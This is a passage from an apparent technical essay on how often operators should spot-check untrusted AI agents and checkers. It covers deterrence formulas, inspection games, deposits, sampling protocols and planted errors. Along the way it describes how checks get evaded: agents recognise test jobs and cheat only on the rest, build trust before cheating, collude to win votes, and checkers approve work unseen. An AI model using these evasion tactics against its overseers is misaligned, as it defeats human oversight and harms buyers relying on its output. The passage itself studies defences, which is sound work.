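Voiding a worker's earlier results works only if nobody has relied on them yet. The volunteer projects could wait until the end of a batch to use results, but a marketplace buyer may have traded on a false quote within seconds. The operator can withhold the worker's payment, but a five-cent refund would not cover a $200 loss.

Take an agent that cheats until the operator catches it and then stays out for good. Each violation has a probability q d of leading to a catch. The first catch therefore comes on average at violation number 1/(q d), and all the violations before it went unnoticed. Their average number is

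1/(q d) − 1 = (1 − q d) / (q d)

In the marketplace, a check rate of 10% lets through about 10 bad jobs per bad identity, or $2,000. If the operator could void earlier work, the worst case would be 4.1 bad jobs, or about $820.

| Check rate | Chance of a catch within 10 violations | Average undetected violations | Average loss per bad identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 110 | $22,000 |
| 10% | 61% | 10 | $2,000 |
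| 50% | 99.7% | 1.2 | $240 |
| 100% | almost 100% | 0.1 | $22 |

These figures are averages, and some identities do far more damage. At a 10% check rate, about one in 17 commits at least 30 undetected violations, which cost at least $6,000.

An agent that cheats on one job in a hundred gets an average of ten bad jobs past the checks before its first catch, the same as an agent that cheats on every job. But catching it takes about 1,100 jobs instead of 11, and the operator has to run 111 checks instead of one, which uses far more of the budget.

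Expulsion still saves a lot of money if a few identities are responsible for most of the violations. Suppose the marketplace's 100 bad jobs a day come from ten agents that deliver ten each, and the operator checks 10% of jobs. If it only rejects the bad jobs it finds, the undetected loss over 30 days is $546,000. If it expels each agent at the first catch, and none returns, the loss is about $20,000. The checks cost $30,000 in both cases. If the violations are accidents spread evenly over all the agents, expulsion doesn't reduce the loss, because the replacements fail just as often.

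Expulsion also changes the best check rate. With one-off jobs, the operator did best by checking everything or nothing. Now suppose that B new bad identities arrive each day and that each one cheats until the operator catches it. The daily total is

N q c + B L (1 − q d) / (q d)

The combined cost of checks and undetected loss is lowest when the check rate q equals the square root of B L / (N c d), as long as that is below one. With one new bad identity a day, the best check rate in the marketplace is about 15%. The checks then cost $1,490 a day and the undetected loss is $1,290, totaling $2,780. Checking every job would cost over $10,000 a day. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of new bad identities only doubles the best check rate.

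### Mistaken expulsions

A mistaken flag does more harm when it leads to expulsion. Suppose an operator checks 10% of jobs, expels a worker after one failed check, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest jobs it checks. It will expel 39% of its honest workers within their first 500 jobs. If it also voids their earlier work, each mistaken expulsion discards hundreds of good jobs.

Running a second, independent check on every flagged job before acting lowers the 39% to about 0.5%. The second check also misses one real violation in ten, so the average number of undetected violations per bad identity rises from 10.1 to 11.3, which adds only about $250 in losses.

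A second check does not protect honest workers that deliver a bad job by accident. An agent with an accidental failure rate of 0.6% has about a 24% chance of being correctly caught at least once in 500 jobs. Sarmenta was reluctant to ban workers permanently because a power fluctuation could make an honest machine return a wrong result.

### Workers that recognise a check

Sarmenta's results depend on workers being unable to tell a spotter from an ordinary job, which he knew was difficult to ensure for some kinds of work. In a code-breaking project, each worker searches a range of possible keys, and the right answer for nearly every range is "not found". A lazy worker can give that answer without searching and pass almost any check. To catch that worker, the master must send a range that contains the key. It will know of few such ranges, if any, and workers will learn to recognise them if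 it reuses them.

A saboteur that recognises a spotter does that job properly and cheats on the others. In the earlier example, with f and q at 10% and 50 jobs each, the worst-case error rate was about 0.8%. If saboteurs recognise half the spotters, the real check rate falls to 5% and the worst-case error rate rises to about 1.6%. If they recognise nine out of ten, the error rate rises to 6.3%.

Credibility scores make this worse, because a saboteur that recognises the checks earns trust by passing them. After 200 passed checks, the formula puts the chance of a wrong result at 0.1%, even if every real job the worker returned was wrong. Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, concluded that credibility voting could then hardly guarantee its error rate, and they called making unrecognisable checks an open problem. They changed the credibility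 formula to allow for workers that detect some of the checks. They also had the master count votes on ordinary jobs as checks, which gives workers no planted job to recognise. In their simulations, these changes sped up the computation without weakening the guarantee.

The same problem arises with language-model agents that recognise a test. An operator who can easily check real work can avoid the problem by choosing which jobs to check at random after delivery, because the agent then has no test to recognise while it works. Planted jobs are useful mainly where checking a real job would mean redoing it.

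### Workers that cooperate

Voting is reliable only to the extent that voters are independent. *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* (Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, 2012) simulated 100 workers, including 35 saboteurs that could agree on the same wrong answer. When saboteurs cheated on every job and coordinated more than 40% of their answers, accepting any two matching results pushed the error rate above the 5% target. A method that expelled every worker on the losing side of a vote, and voided its results, stayed within the target at every level of coordination and finished about twice as many jobs. Because saboteurs were a minority overall, even those that won some votes soon lost others.

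But each simulated saboteur decided at random which jobs to spoil. A better-organised group would compare assignments and cheat only where it was sure to win the vote, a case that Sarmenta had left open. If the group controls a fifth of the workers and each job goes to two of them, it will hold both copies of about 4% of the jobs. It can spoil all of these without losing a vote. To catch it, the operator needs checks that do not depend on other workers.

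A saboteur can also work honestly until the master trusts it and then cheat on everything. Sarmenta suggested limiting how many passed checks count towards credibility, so that no worker becomes trusted enough to escape scrutiny, though this means repeating somewhat more work. Watanabe, Fukushi and colleagues later tested credibility voting against saboteurs that abruptly change how often they cheat. By their analysis, the method keeps its promised error rate however the cheating varies over time, provided its parameters stay within limits they derived.

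## How often must an agent be checked to make cheating unprofitable?

Suppose a worker cheats whenever cheating is more profitable. It charges $30 for a job and spends $20 on computing to do it properly, so honest work earns it $10. If it delivers invented data instead, it saves the $20, so its gain from cheating, G, is $20. If a check catches it, the buyer withholds the $30 and the worker forfeits a $90 deposit. It then loses $90 instead of earning $10, so the penalty, S, is $100.

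At a check rate q and a catch probability d, cheating changes the worker's average profit on the job, compared with honest work, by

(1 − q d) G − q d S

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

q d ≥ G / (G + S)

In the marketplace the right-hand side is $20 / $120, or 16.7%. Because a check catches nine bad jobs in ten, the operator has to check 16.7% / 0.9, or about 18.5%, of jobs. That costs $1,850 a day, compared with $10,000 for checking everything. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modeled offenders as weighing the profit from a crime against the chance and size of the punishment.

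The buyer's $200 loss does not appear in the condition, because the cheat doesn't bear it. It still matters for faults, which penalties don't deter. If faults make up 0.3 percentage points of the 1% violation rate and cheating the other 0.7, checking 18.5% of jobs stops the cheating but leaves 30 accidental failures a day, with an undetected loss of $5,000. Including the cost of checks, the total is $6,850, against $10,600 for checking everything. If faults make up 0.6 points, full checking costs slightly less, at $11,200 against $11,850, because the fault rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56%. The operator should check often enough to deter cheating, and check every job only if the faults alone would justify it.

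The required check rate rises from 18.5% to 24.7% if the buyer pays on delivery and can't get the money back. A worker that fails a check then keeps its $20 gain and loses only its $90 deposit, so q d must be at least G / S with S = $90. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, use this version for services that sell language model output, where holding back payment until after a possible check would slow down every request.

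Both versions assume that the operator commits to a checking rate and keeps to it. Once cheating stops, the checks find only accidental violations, so an operator that is free to stop checking will be tempted to do so and save the $1,850.

### Larger penalties, fewer checks

Becker's framework implies that a designer can trade the chance of punishment against its size. With a gain of $20 and a 90% catch probability, the trade looks like this:

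| Penalty S | Check rate needed | Cost of checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (lost profit only, no deposit) | 74% | $7,410 |
| $100 | 18.5% | $1,850 |
| $1,000 | 2.2% | $218 |
| $10,000 | 0.22% | $22 |

Withholding payment is a weak penalty by itself. Without a deposit, the minimum checking rate, G / (G + S), equals the share of the price that the worker would have spent on doing the job. Here that is $20 out of $30, or two-thirds.

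The threat of expulsion can replace a deposit. A worker that expects 500 more jobs at $10 profit each stands to lose about $5,000, which lowers the required check rate to about 0.4%. This holds only if the worker can't easily return under another name and isn't about to leave.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a framework for auditing companies that sell access to language models by testing a random sample of their answers. If a company cheats on 10% of requests, and a test detects a bad answer only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. With the marketplace's better check, 32 audits are enough. The number of audits needed is the same whether a company handles a million requests a day or a billion, and large suppliers have the most future business to lose if caught.

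The gain from cheating grows with volume, though, so the penalty must grow too. If one supplier handles all 10,000 jobs and the operator checks 32 of them, a penalty of about $6,900 removes the profit from faking any job. At a million jobs with the same 32 checks, the penalty must be about $694,000. Losing the contract may well cost a supplier of that size as much.

Penalties can also make up for weak checks. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a system in which a worker proves cryptographically that it ran parts of a language model correctly. For the open model Llama-2-70B, the computation is split into 163 pieces. The worker proves the first and last pieces, plus three drawn at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. To make cheating for a $20 gain unprofitable, the penalty would have to be about $1,050 if every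 job went through this check, and about $10,700 if one job in ten did.

### Where larger penalties stop working

A penalty can't exceed what the agent has to lose. The simplest remedy is a deposit on each job, but the locked money could earn a yield elsewhere, which Shang and colleagues put at 4.7% to 7.4% a year. If the yield is 5% and the marketplace holds each deposit for a day, a $90 deposit on every job costs the workers about $120 a day in total. A $10,000 deposit costs them about $13,700 a day, far more than the checks it replaces. The cheapest combination is a deposit of roughly $370 and a check rate of 5.5%, which together cost a little over $1,000 a day.

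A single deposit deters cheating less when it covers many jobs. Suppose a worker has 50 jobs open, one $90 deposit behind all of them, and an 18.5% chance of a check on each. If it fakes all 50, it saves $1,000 in computing. Checks catch about nine, which costs it $250 in payments and the $90 deposit, so it still finishes about $660 ahead of an honest worker. The deposit has to grow with the number of jobs that buyers have not yet accepted.

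Shang and colleagues analyse a similar problem that arises when a worker forfeits only part of its deposit. Suppose a worker gains $20 from each job it cheats on, and checks catch one violation in five. Each time it is caught, it keeps its payments but loses 20% of whatever remains of a $500 deposit. The first catch costs $100, so cheating on one job loses the worker $20 on average, which equals the gain. But the second catch costs only $80 and the third $64. If the worker cheats on 50 jobs, it gains $1,000 and loses $446 over ten catches. It can never lose more than $500, however often it is caught. If the operator makes the worker refill the deposit after every catch, each catch costs $100.

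It is less clear how much this warning matters in practice. Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating would raise an operator's profit by 1.5% to 8.2% on three existing services, but that estimate assumes a deposit that only just makes a single act of cheating unprofitable. Elsewhere they put real deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per request, with audit rates of 0.5% to 1% and forfeits of 10% to 25% of the deposit. They also put the saving from running a cheaper model at no more than 40% of the reward. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the average forfeit per act of cheating is 50% of the reward, while their stricter condition for repeated cheating requires about 41%. By these figures, the deposits look large enough, and the warning applies mainly to services that set the deposit as low as the single-act condition allows.

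Errors limit penalties as well. An honest worker that fails a check by mistake loses the $100 and also the $20 it spent on the work. If checks wrongly flag a share h of honest jobs, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition changes to

q (d − h) ≥ G / (G + S)

At h = 1%, this raises the check rate only from 18.5% to 18.7%. The honest worker's average loss from mistakes is q h (G + S). At the lowest check rate that deters cheating, this equals G h / (d − h), or 22 cents a job. That amount doesn't depend on the penalty S, so raising the penalty and cutting the checks to match does not change it.

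A larger penalty makes an honest worker's losses rarer but bigger, with about the same average loss per job. With a $100 penalty, the worker loses $120 about once in 530 jobs. With a $10,000 penalty, it loses $10,020 about once in 45,000 jobs. An honest worker that does 1,000 jobs a year at $10 profit each would then have a 2% chance each year of losing a whole year's earnings. Small operators would probably stay away or raise their prices.

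Shang and colleagues simulated the extreme case where one failed audit takes the entire deposit. Every cheating strategy they tried left the operator 84% to 87% worse off than honesty, but each false alarm took an honest operator's entire deposit. They say this is why existing services take only part of the deposit. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) finds the same tension among auditors who vote in a committee and pay a penalty when they disagree with its verdict. In its simulation, a low penalty let auditors who were right only 65% of the time make a profit, while too high a penalty would push honest auditors to avoid difficult cases.

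Penalties reduce faults only by giving the agent's owner a reason to make the agent more reliable. At the deterrence threshold, a faulty job costs the owner $20 on average, because the fault has a one-in-six chance of being caught, which costs the owner $120. If the agent fails on 0.6% of jobs, the owner would therefore pay up to 12 cents a job for a more reliable one. That incentive is small, given that each accepted failure costs the buyer $200.

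If an attacker hijacks someone else's agent, the owner loses the deposit and the attacker loses nothing. Other attackers care about money but earn it outside the marketplace, for example by trading against a buyer who relies on a false quote. If every job is checked and each check has a 90% chance of catching cheating, a $100 penalty deters gains of up to $900. If the false quote is worth $5,000 to the seller, even checking every job is not enough unless the penalty is at least about $560.

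### Proof of Sampling

A protocol from 2024, Proof of Sampling, applies the deterrence condition to networks in which strangers' machines run AI models for pay. It works as follows:

1. One machine, the asserter, runs the job and publishes the result. Doing the work costs C, and the payment is R.
2. With a fixed probability, the protocol opens a challenge. Otherwise it accepts the result.
3. In a challenge, it picks one or more other machines at random, the validators, which run the same job again. Usually they only have to compare hashes, short fingerprints of the results.
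4. If the results match, the asserter and the validators receive their payments. If they don't, a vote decides who is wrong, and an asserter that cheated loses its deposit S.

The protocol also allows for collusion. If the asserter's allies control a share r of the network and will approve anything, a challenge with one validator exposes a cheat with probability only 1 − r.

An honest asserter earns R − C. One that skips the work saves C, and earns R unless a challenge reaches an independent validator, in which case it loses both the payment and the deposit. If q is the probability of a challenge, its average profit is R − q (1 − r)(R + S). The fees that allied validators collect are the same either way and cancel out. Honesty pays better when

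q > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

This is the earlier condition in other symbols. The gain from cheating, G, is the cost of the work, C, and the catch probability, d, is 1 − r. The protocol's S is only the deposit, while the earlier S also includes the lost profit, so the protocol's R + S equals the earlier G + S. With a $30 price, $20 of computing, a $90 deposit and allies controlling 10% of the network, the challenge probability has to exceed 18.5%, the same as for the marketplace.

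The protocol's own example uses a much larger deposit. With a payment of 1.2 times the cost of the work, a deposit of 150 times that cost and r = 10%, challenging 0.735% of jobs is enough and adds about 0.7% to the computing. For a job that costs $20 to do, the worker deposits $3,000 and earns an honest profit of $4, so the deposit equals the profit from 750 jobs.

Adding a second validator nearly doubles the extra computing needed for challenges. It raises the catch probability from 90% to 99%, which cuts the required challenge rate to 0.67%, but each challenge then takes two runs.

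The colluding share, r, matters much more. In the marketplace example, an r of 50% raises the required challenge rate to 33%, and if r is above 83%, even challenging every job is not enough. If the protocol gave every identity an equal chance of being picked as a validator, anyone who could create identities for a few cents each could push r that high. Picking validators in proportion to their deposits makes a large r expensive.

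The result also assumes that operators care only about money, that two honest runs give the same output, that the protocol can always collect the deposit, and that validators repeat the work. The last assumption is shaky, because a validator that expects everyone else to be honest can save effort by approving the output without checking it. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves this for a general class of such schemes.

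The worker also must not know in advance which work will be challenged. Lim and Yong studied the case where the worker can compute the random draw from its own sealed record. It can then falsify a piece, check the draw, and try again until the draw misses the false piece. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They therefore require randomness from an outside source, released only after the worker has sealed its record. *VeriLLM* (2025) also draws its samples after the workers have committed to their results, and it disguises audits as ordinary requests.

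### Random audits in EigenAI

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's service, which runs language models for buyers who need to prove later what the model produced. Operators put down deposits. For each request, the operator publishes an encrypted, signed record, which anyone can dispute for a limited time.

Checking has two levels. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen machines repeat the request. These audits can't impose a penalty, but they maintain a steady chance of discovery. If the results differ, someone can file a full challenge. A larger committee, chosen in proportion to deposits, then repeats the request on sealed hardware and compares the output byte by byte. If fewer than two-thirds of its members get the operator's result, the operator forfeits its deposit, part of which goes to the challenger and the committee.

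Alves and colleagues calculate that cheating loses money when the checking rate is above G / (G + S), where G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit. However, the caption of their payoff diagram gives the threshold as G / S. With a gain of $20 and a deposit of $100, the two thresholds are 16.7% and 20%. The higher one is the safe choice if operators keep their payment after a failed challenge.

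Language models usually give slightly different results from run to run, so an honest operator could fail a comparison and set off a false alarm. With modified software, 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip matched exactly, and requests took only about 1.8% longer. Runs on two different generations of chip never matched, so an auditor whose chip was from a different generation than the operator's would wrongly accuse every honest operator.

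Alves and colleagues write that cheating loses money at any reasonable chance of a challenge. Their paper gives no audit rate or deposit size, and its tests cover reproducibility and speed, not whether the penalties deter cheating. The claim is plausible when an operator saves a few cents by running a cheaper model. But they also propose the service for settling bets in prediction markets, where an operator might gain a million dollars by falsifying one answer. With a million-dollar deposit, the chance of catching the operator would have to be at least 50% to make cheating unprofitable.

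### Claims of different value

Check rates should vary with the worker's gain from cheating. Suppose cheating gains $5 on each of 5,000 of the marketplace's daily jobs, $20 on each of 4,000 and $60 on each of 1,000, and the penalty is $100 for every job. The required rates are 5.3%, 18.5% and 41.7%, and the checks cost about $1,420 a day. Applying the 41.7% rate to all the jobs would cost $4,170. These rates depend on the worker's gain, whereas the ranking by p d L / c for a limited budget depends on the buyer's loss, so the two methods can assign checks to different jobs.

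Setting the rates is harder when agents choose what to claim. A worker might claim to have used an expensive model when it used a cheap one, or a person might understate their savings to qualify for a benefit. In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied an early version of this problem, called costly state verification, in which a lender can learn what a borrower earned only by paying for an inspection. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this work to large groups of agents who may all lie at once.

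In their model, each agent is entitled to one of several payments but can claim any of them. An agency announces how often it will audit each claim. Audits are always right, and a liar who faces one pays a penalty, written pen, at least as large as the payment it claimed, written pay. A lie is therefore worth pay minus the audit probability times pen. To hold the value of every lie to some level u, the agency sets

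audit probability = (pay − u) / pen

for each claim that pays more than u, and leaves the others alone. Equal values matter because liars all go to the most profitable false claim. If one claim is worth more to them than the rest, the extra audits on the rest achieve nothing.

The form of the penalty determines which claims need more audits. Das and colleagues note that a driver in Virginia who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, the state has to catch 4.8% of evaders to make a $5 toll worth paying, and 16.7% for a $20 toll. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover on the deal. When a fine is proportional to the gain, the required catch rate is the same for gains of any size, here 20% for a fine of five times turnover and 10% for ten times.

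In their two-type example, half of the agents are entitled to 1 and half to 2. The penalty is 3 for a false low claim, which nobody has a reason to make, and 4 for a false high claim. An audit costs the agency 1. An agent entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and an expected 2 − 4a by lying, where a is the share of high claims that the agency audits. Lying is therefore unprofitable when a is above one quarter.

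At an audit rate of exactly one quarter, these agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, which here means they all lie. The agency's payoff is the value of paying the right people, minus payments and audit costs, plus penalties. It is 0.25 per agent at one quarter and jumps to almost 1.875 just above, where everyone tells the truth. For any rate above one quarter, some lower rate still above one quarter gives a slightly higher payoff, so no rate is exactly optimal, though the agency can get as close to 1.875 as it likes.

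The lack of an exact optimum matters less in practice than the fact that checking slightly too little loses much more than checking slightly too much. Auditing 26% of high claims gives the agency a payoff of 1.87, while auditing 24% gives it 0.24. In the marketplace, checking one percentage point above the 18.5% threshold costs $100 a day. Checking one point below it could bring back an undetected loss of about $11,800 a day, if cheating accounts for 0.7 points of the violation rate. Operators can only estimate G and d, so they should set their checking rate well above the threshold.

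Sometimes the agency should tolerate lying. In the same example, if fewer than about 6% of agents had the low entitlement, it would be cheaper to pay the false claims and never audit, because nearly every audit would fall on an honest agent. Das and colleagues also find this pattern in simulations with three levels. In general, everyone below some level makes the same false claim and everyone above it tells the truth, so with 200 levels, the search for a near-optimal plan only has to compare about 40,000 candidates.

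The paper also proves that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off. If penalties double, the agency can halve every audit rate without changing the agents' choices. But audits in the model never accuse an honest agent, which removes the main argument against large penalties. The paper leaves noisy audits to future work.

A fixed audit budget that deters lying when agents are honest can fail when many of them lie. If everyone in the two-type example is honest, half of the agents make high claims, and auditing a quarter of those means auditing 12.5% of all agents. Suppose the agency can audit 20%. That is enough while agents are honest, but if they all claim the high payment, the audits cover only 20% of high claims, below the one-quarter threshold, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues show that with any budget up to 25%, universal lying is an equilibrium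 however the agency spends the budget. Above 25%, the agency can rule it out by announcing that it will move the whole budget to the high claims whenever it receives more of them than honest agents would make, but this requires knowing how many agents qualify.

When audits cost money but the agency has no fixed budget, it does no better by waiting to see the claims before setting audit rates than by announcing fixed rates in advance. The proof requires that penalties grow no faster, proportionally, than payments, which holds when the penalty is a fee plus a multiple of the payment.

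An agency that doesn't know the mix of entitlements can learn which plan works. In each round, Das and colleagues' algorithm picks one of the candidate plans at random, observes how well the agency did, and makes the better-performing plans more likely next time. The algorithm guarantees a limit on the average shortfall per round relative to the best single plan in hindsight. That limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. This works even if the mix changes every round. The algorithm needs to see the agency's true payoff after each round, including losses from lies that no audit caught. A marketplace operator would learn that figure late, if at all, because a buyer may not notice a bad job for weeks.

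## What happens when the checker can skip the work?

An 18.5% check rate deters cheating in the marketplace only if workers believe the operator will keep to it. If nobody can hold the operator to that rate, it could quietly skip checks, and workers will expect it to.

Suppose the operator can't commit to checking. The worker decides whether to cheat, the operator decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the early versions to Cold War research on how to catch a country that secretly breaks an arms treaty.

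The table shows the average payoffs on one job, compared with an honest job that the operator doesn't check. The gain from cheating is still $20 and the penalty $100, and the operator bears the buyer's $200 loss.

| | Operator checks | Operator skips |
|---|---|---|
| Worker is honest | worker $0, operator −$1 | worker $0, operator $0 |
| Worker cheats | worker −$88, operator −$21 | worker +$20, operator −$200 |

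In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the operator always checks, workers stay honest, so checking is wasted effort and the operator stops. Workers then start cheating, and the operator starts checking again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

Workers are indifferent between cheating and honesty at the deterrence threshold, so the check rate settles at

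q = G / (d (G + S))

The operator is indifferent between checking and skipping at the break-even rate, so the violation rate settles at

p = c / (d L)

In the marketplace, the check rate is 18.5% and the violation rate is 0.56%. If violations were any rarer, a check would cost more than it saved, so the operator would stop checking and violations would rise again.

At these rates, the operator loses an average of $1.11 per job whether it checks or not. An operator that can commit to a check rate just above 18.5% pays $0.19 per job and faces no deliberate cheating. Committing therefore saves about $9,260 a day. Workers don't gain when the operator can't commit, because at an 18.5% check rate cheating earns them the same as honest work.

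The $1.11 is c / d, so it doesn't depend on how much a bad job costs. If a bad job cost $2,000 instead of $200, violations would be a tenth as common, but each would cost ten times as much.

Accidents count towards the 0.56%. If 0.3% of jobs fail by accident, cheating makes up the other 0.26%. Making the agents more reliable would not lower the total, because more of them would cheat until checking was worthwhile again. But if accidents alone exceed 0.56%, the operator will want to check every job, which stops the cheating without any promise to check.

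### Heavier penalties and fewer checks

The best-known result about this game is that a heavier penalty does not reduce violations. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compared a driver who might speed with a person who might go out without an umbrella. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out without umbrellas, but the chance of meeting a police patrol does depend on how many people speed. He called treating a thinking opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In his game between the police and the public, raising the fine or rewarding people who obey the law reduces policing and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged.

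Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so the penalty S affects the check rate but not the violation rate. If the marketplace raises the penalty from $100 to $1,000, the check rate falls from 18.5% to 2.2% and the violation rate stays at 0.56%. The operator spends $218 a day on checks instead of $1,850, but its daily undetected loss rises from $9,260 to $10,890, so it saves nothing overall. An operator that could commit to a check rate in advance would keep the whole saving on checks.

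Without commitment, cheating falls only if checking becomes more attractive to the operator. Lowering the cost of a check to 50 cents would halve the violation rate. Letting the operator keep the fines would also help. In the version of the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine reduces violations. If the marketplace operator kept each forfeited $90 deposit, the violation rate would fall from 0.56% to 0.38%, and with a $1,000 deposit it would fall to 0.09%. But the operator would then also profit from false accusations, so somebody else would have to settle disputes.

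Tsebelis argued that his result doesn't require players who calculate perfectly. It also holds approximately when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and when players switch to whichever choice has been working better. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same conclusion with two further models, one where both sides have incomplete information and one where they have more than two options. He accepted, however, that a heavier penalty can reduce violations until the police notice and cut back. That delay could be long for a marketplace operator that reviews its check rate once a year.

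Repeated play weakens the result further. Suppose workers trust the operator's promise until they learn that it has stopped checking, after which both sides play the one-off game. Skipping the checks saves $1,850 a day while the trust lasts and costs $9,260 a day afterwards, so one day without trust cancels five days of savings. If workers would find out within a month, an operator that expects to stay in business for another year should keep its promise. This only works if workers can observe the check rate, for example from a public log of which jobs the operator checked.

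The operator can also give up the choice of whether to check. In Proof of Sampling, the protocol opens challenges at a fixed rate. Another option is to hire an inspector who has no interest in saving the operator money. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites economic work in which this restores the commitment to checking but allows the inspector and the workers to collude.

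### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the penalty result on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, then half could steal from each other while the other half acted as inspectors. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. Each of the two experiments had 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points and 15 with a fine of 25, in opposite orders.

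The game predicts that half of the potential thieves will steal whatever the fine, and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% when the fine rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
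| 6 points, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The larger fine reduced inspection, but by much less than the game predicts, and it also reduced theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, an early analysis of the same experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the larger fine lowered theft by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15.

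The participants did not simply maximise their winnings. With the small fine and an inspection rate of about 52%, a theft earned 1.9 points on average, yet a large minority did not steal. With the large fine and a rate of about 35%, a theft lost 3.75 points on average, yet a large minority stole. Rauhut and Junker could reproduce this pattern in a simulation only by making the players' decisions about half random. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists.

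It is unclear how much of this applies to software agents. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that people learn slowly in this game, and the student participants played only 30 rounds. Agents that complete thousands of jobs a day and adjust to the results could get closer to the equilibrium, and a heavier penalty would then deter them less than it deterred the students. Their behavior might also be less steady. In Rauhut and Junker's simulation, theft and inspection rates swung widely around the predicted averages when the players had no randomness, and a little randomness quickly damped the swings.

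In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) ran a similar experiment with 200 people and varied the inspectors' reward for catching thieves. In theory, a larger reward should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft fell as predicted, but inspection also rose.

### Checkers who earn only from what they find

So far the checker has also been the one who loses money when a bad job gets through. But the checker is often a third party whose only reason to look is the reward for finding a bad job. If everyone is honest, the checker finds nothing, earns nothing and stops looking. In blockchains this is called the verifier's dilemma.

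Skipped checks are a problem for optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain to save money. A validator posts the results, and the blockchain accepts them unless someone proves them wrong. The design is safe as long as at least one honest party is checking. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) cites an analysis which found that most decentralized systems end up in a mixed equilibrium, where validators cheat some of the time and some of the cheating is never detected.

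The obvious remedy is to pay the checker a bounty for each proven violation. If the checker cares only about the bounty B, the violation rate settles at c / (d B). With a bounty equal to the worker's $90 deposit, the rate in the marketplace is 1.2%, about twice the rate when the operator does its own checking. A $200 bounty brings it back to 0.56%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about $11,100. A bounty larger than the deposit also invites fraud, because a worker could deliver a bad job on purpose and lose $90 while an ally reported it and collected $200.

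Adding checkers doesn't help if they compete for the same bounty. Suppose ten checkers decide independently whether to look at a job, and split a $200 bounty if more than one finds the violation. Workers are still indifferent between cheating and honesty at the same overall chance of being caught, so each checker looks at only about 2% of jobs. The violation rate is about 0.60%, slightly higher than with one checker, because checkers sometimes have to share the bounty.

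Several checkers are more useful when each has to submit an answer that it can't guess or copy. In Proof of Sampling, the validators that repeat a job can't see each other's results until all have finished, and they get paid even if every result matches. In the version for AI services, the buyer compares the results. It gets a discount on its fee when two servers agree, and its fee back plus a third of the penalty when one has cheated, so it has a reason to take part in a routine check.

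Many checks return only "fine" or "faulty". If fewer than 1% of items are faulty, a checker that always answers "fine" without looking at the work is right more than 99% of the time. Ten such checkers would also agree with one another, so their agreement isn't evidence that they did the work.

### Planting errors

The operator can catch a checker that doesn't look by planting errors and seeing whether the checker reports them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what it found.

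Suppose the marketplace operator sends a random 18.5% of jobs to an outside checker for a fee, and fines the checker $50 for each planted error it passes. Skipping a check saves the checker $1. If a share m of the jobs it receives contain planted errors, skipping also raises its average fine per job by m × 0.9 × $50, since a real check would have caught nine in ten. Doing the work pays better if m is above $1 / (0.9 × $50), or 2.2%, which is about 42 planted jobs a day. If each costs $20 to prepare, the scheme costs around $2,700 a day, about a quarter of the $11,110 that the operator loses without commitment.

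Planted errors work like the accidents that kept the operator checking, but they do no damage because the operator knows which jobs contain them and never delivers those jobs to buyers. The checker must not be able to tell them from real violations, which is hard for the same reasons that spotters are hard to disguise in volunteer computing. The operator must also keep planting them after the checker becomes reliable. This is the commitment problem again, but stopping would save only about $840 a day instead of $1,850, and a simple program can do the planting.

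Agarwal and colleagues propose a related method for training AI systems but have not yet tested it. An AI auditor flags suspected wrong answers, and a more expensive judge reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews a random sample of the answers the auditor passed, and a mistake found there can count against both the auditor and the system that wrote the answer. The sample is drawn after both have finished and stays hidden from them.

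Reviewing a sample of passed jobs and fining the checker for missed violations works best when violations are common. In the marketplace, with a violation rate of 0.56% and 5% of passed jobs reviewed, the fine for each missed violation would have to be about $4,000 to make skipping unprofitable. If there were no violations, reviews would find nothing, and the checker could skip its work without being fined. Planted errors avoid this problem because the operator decides how many there are.

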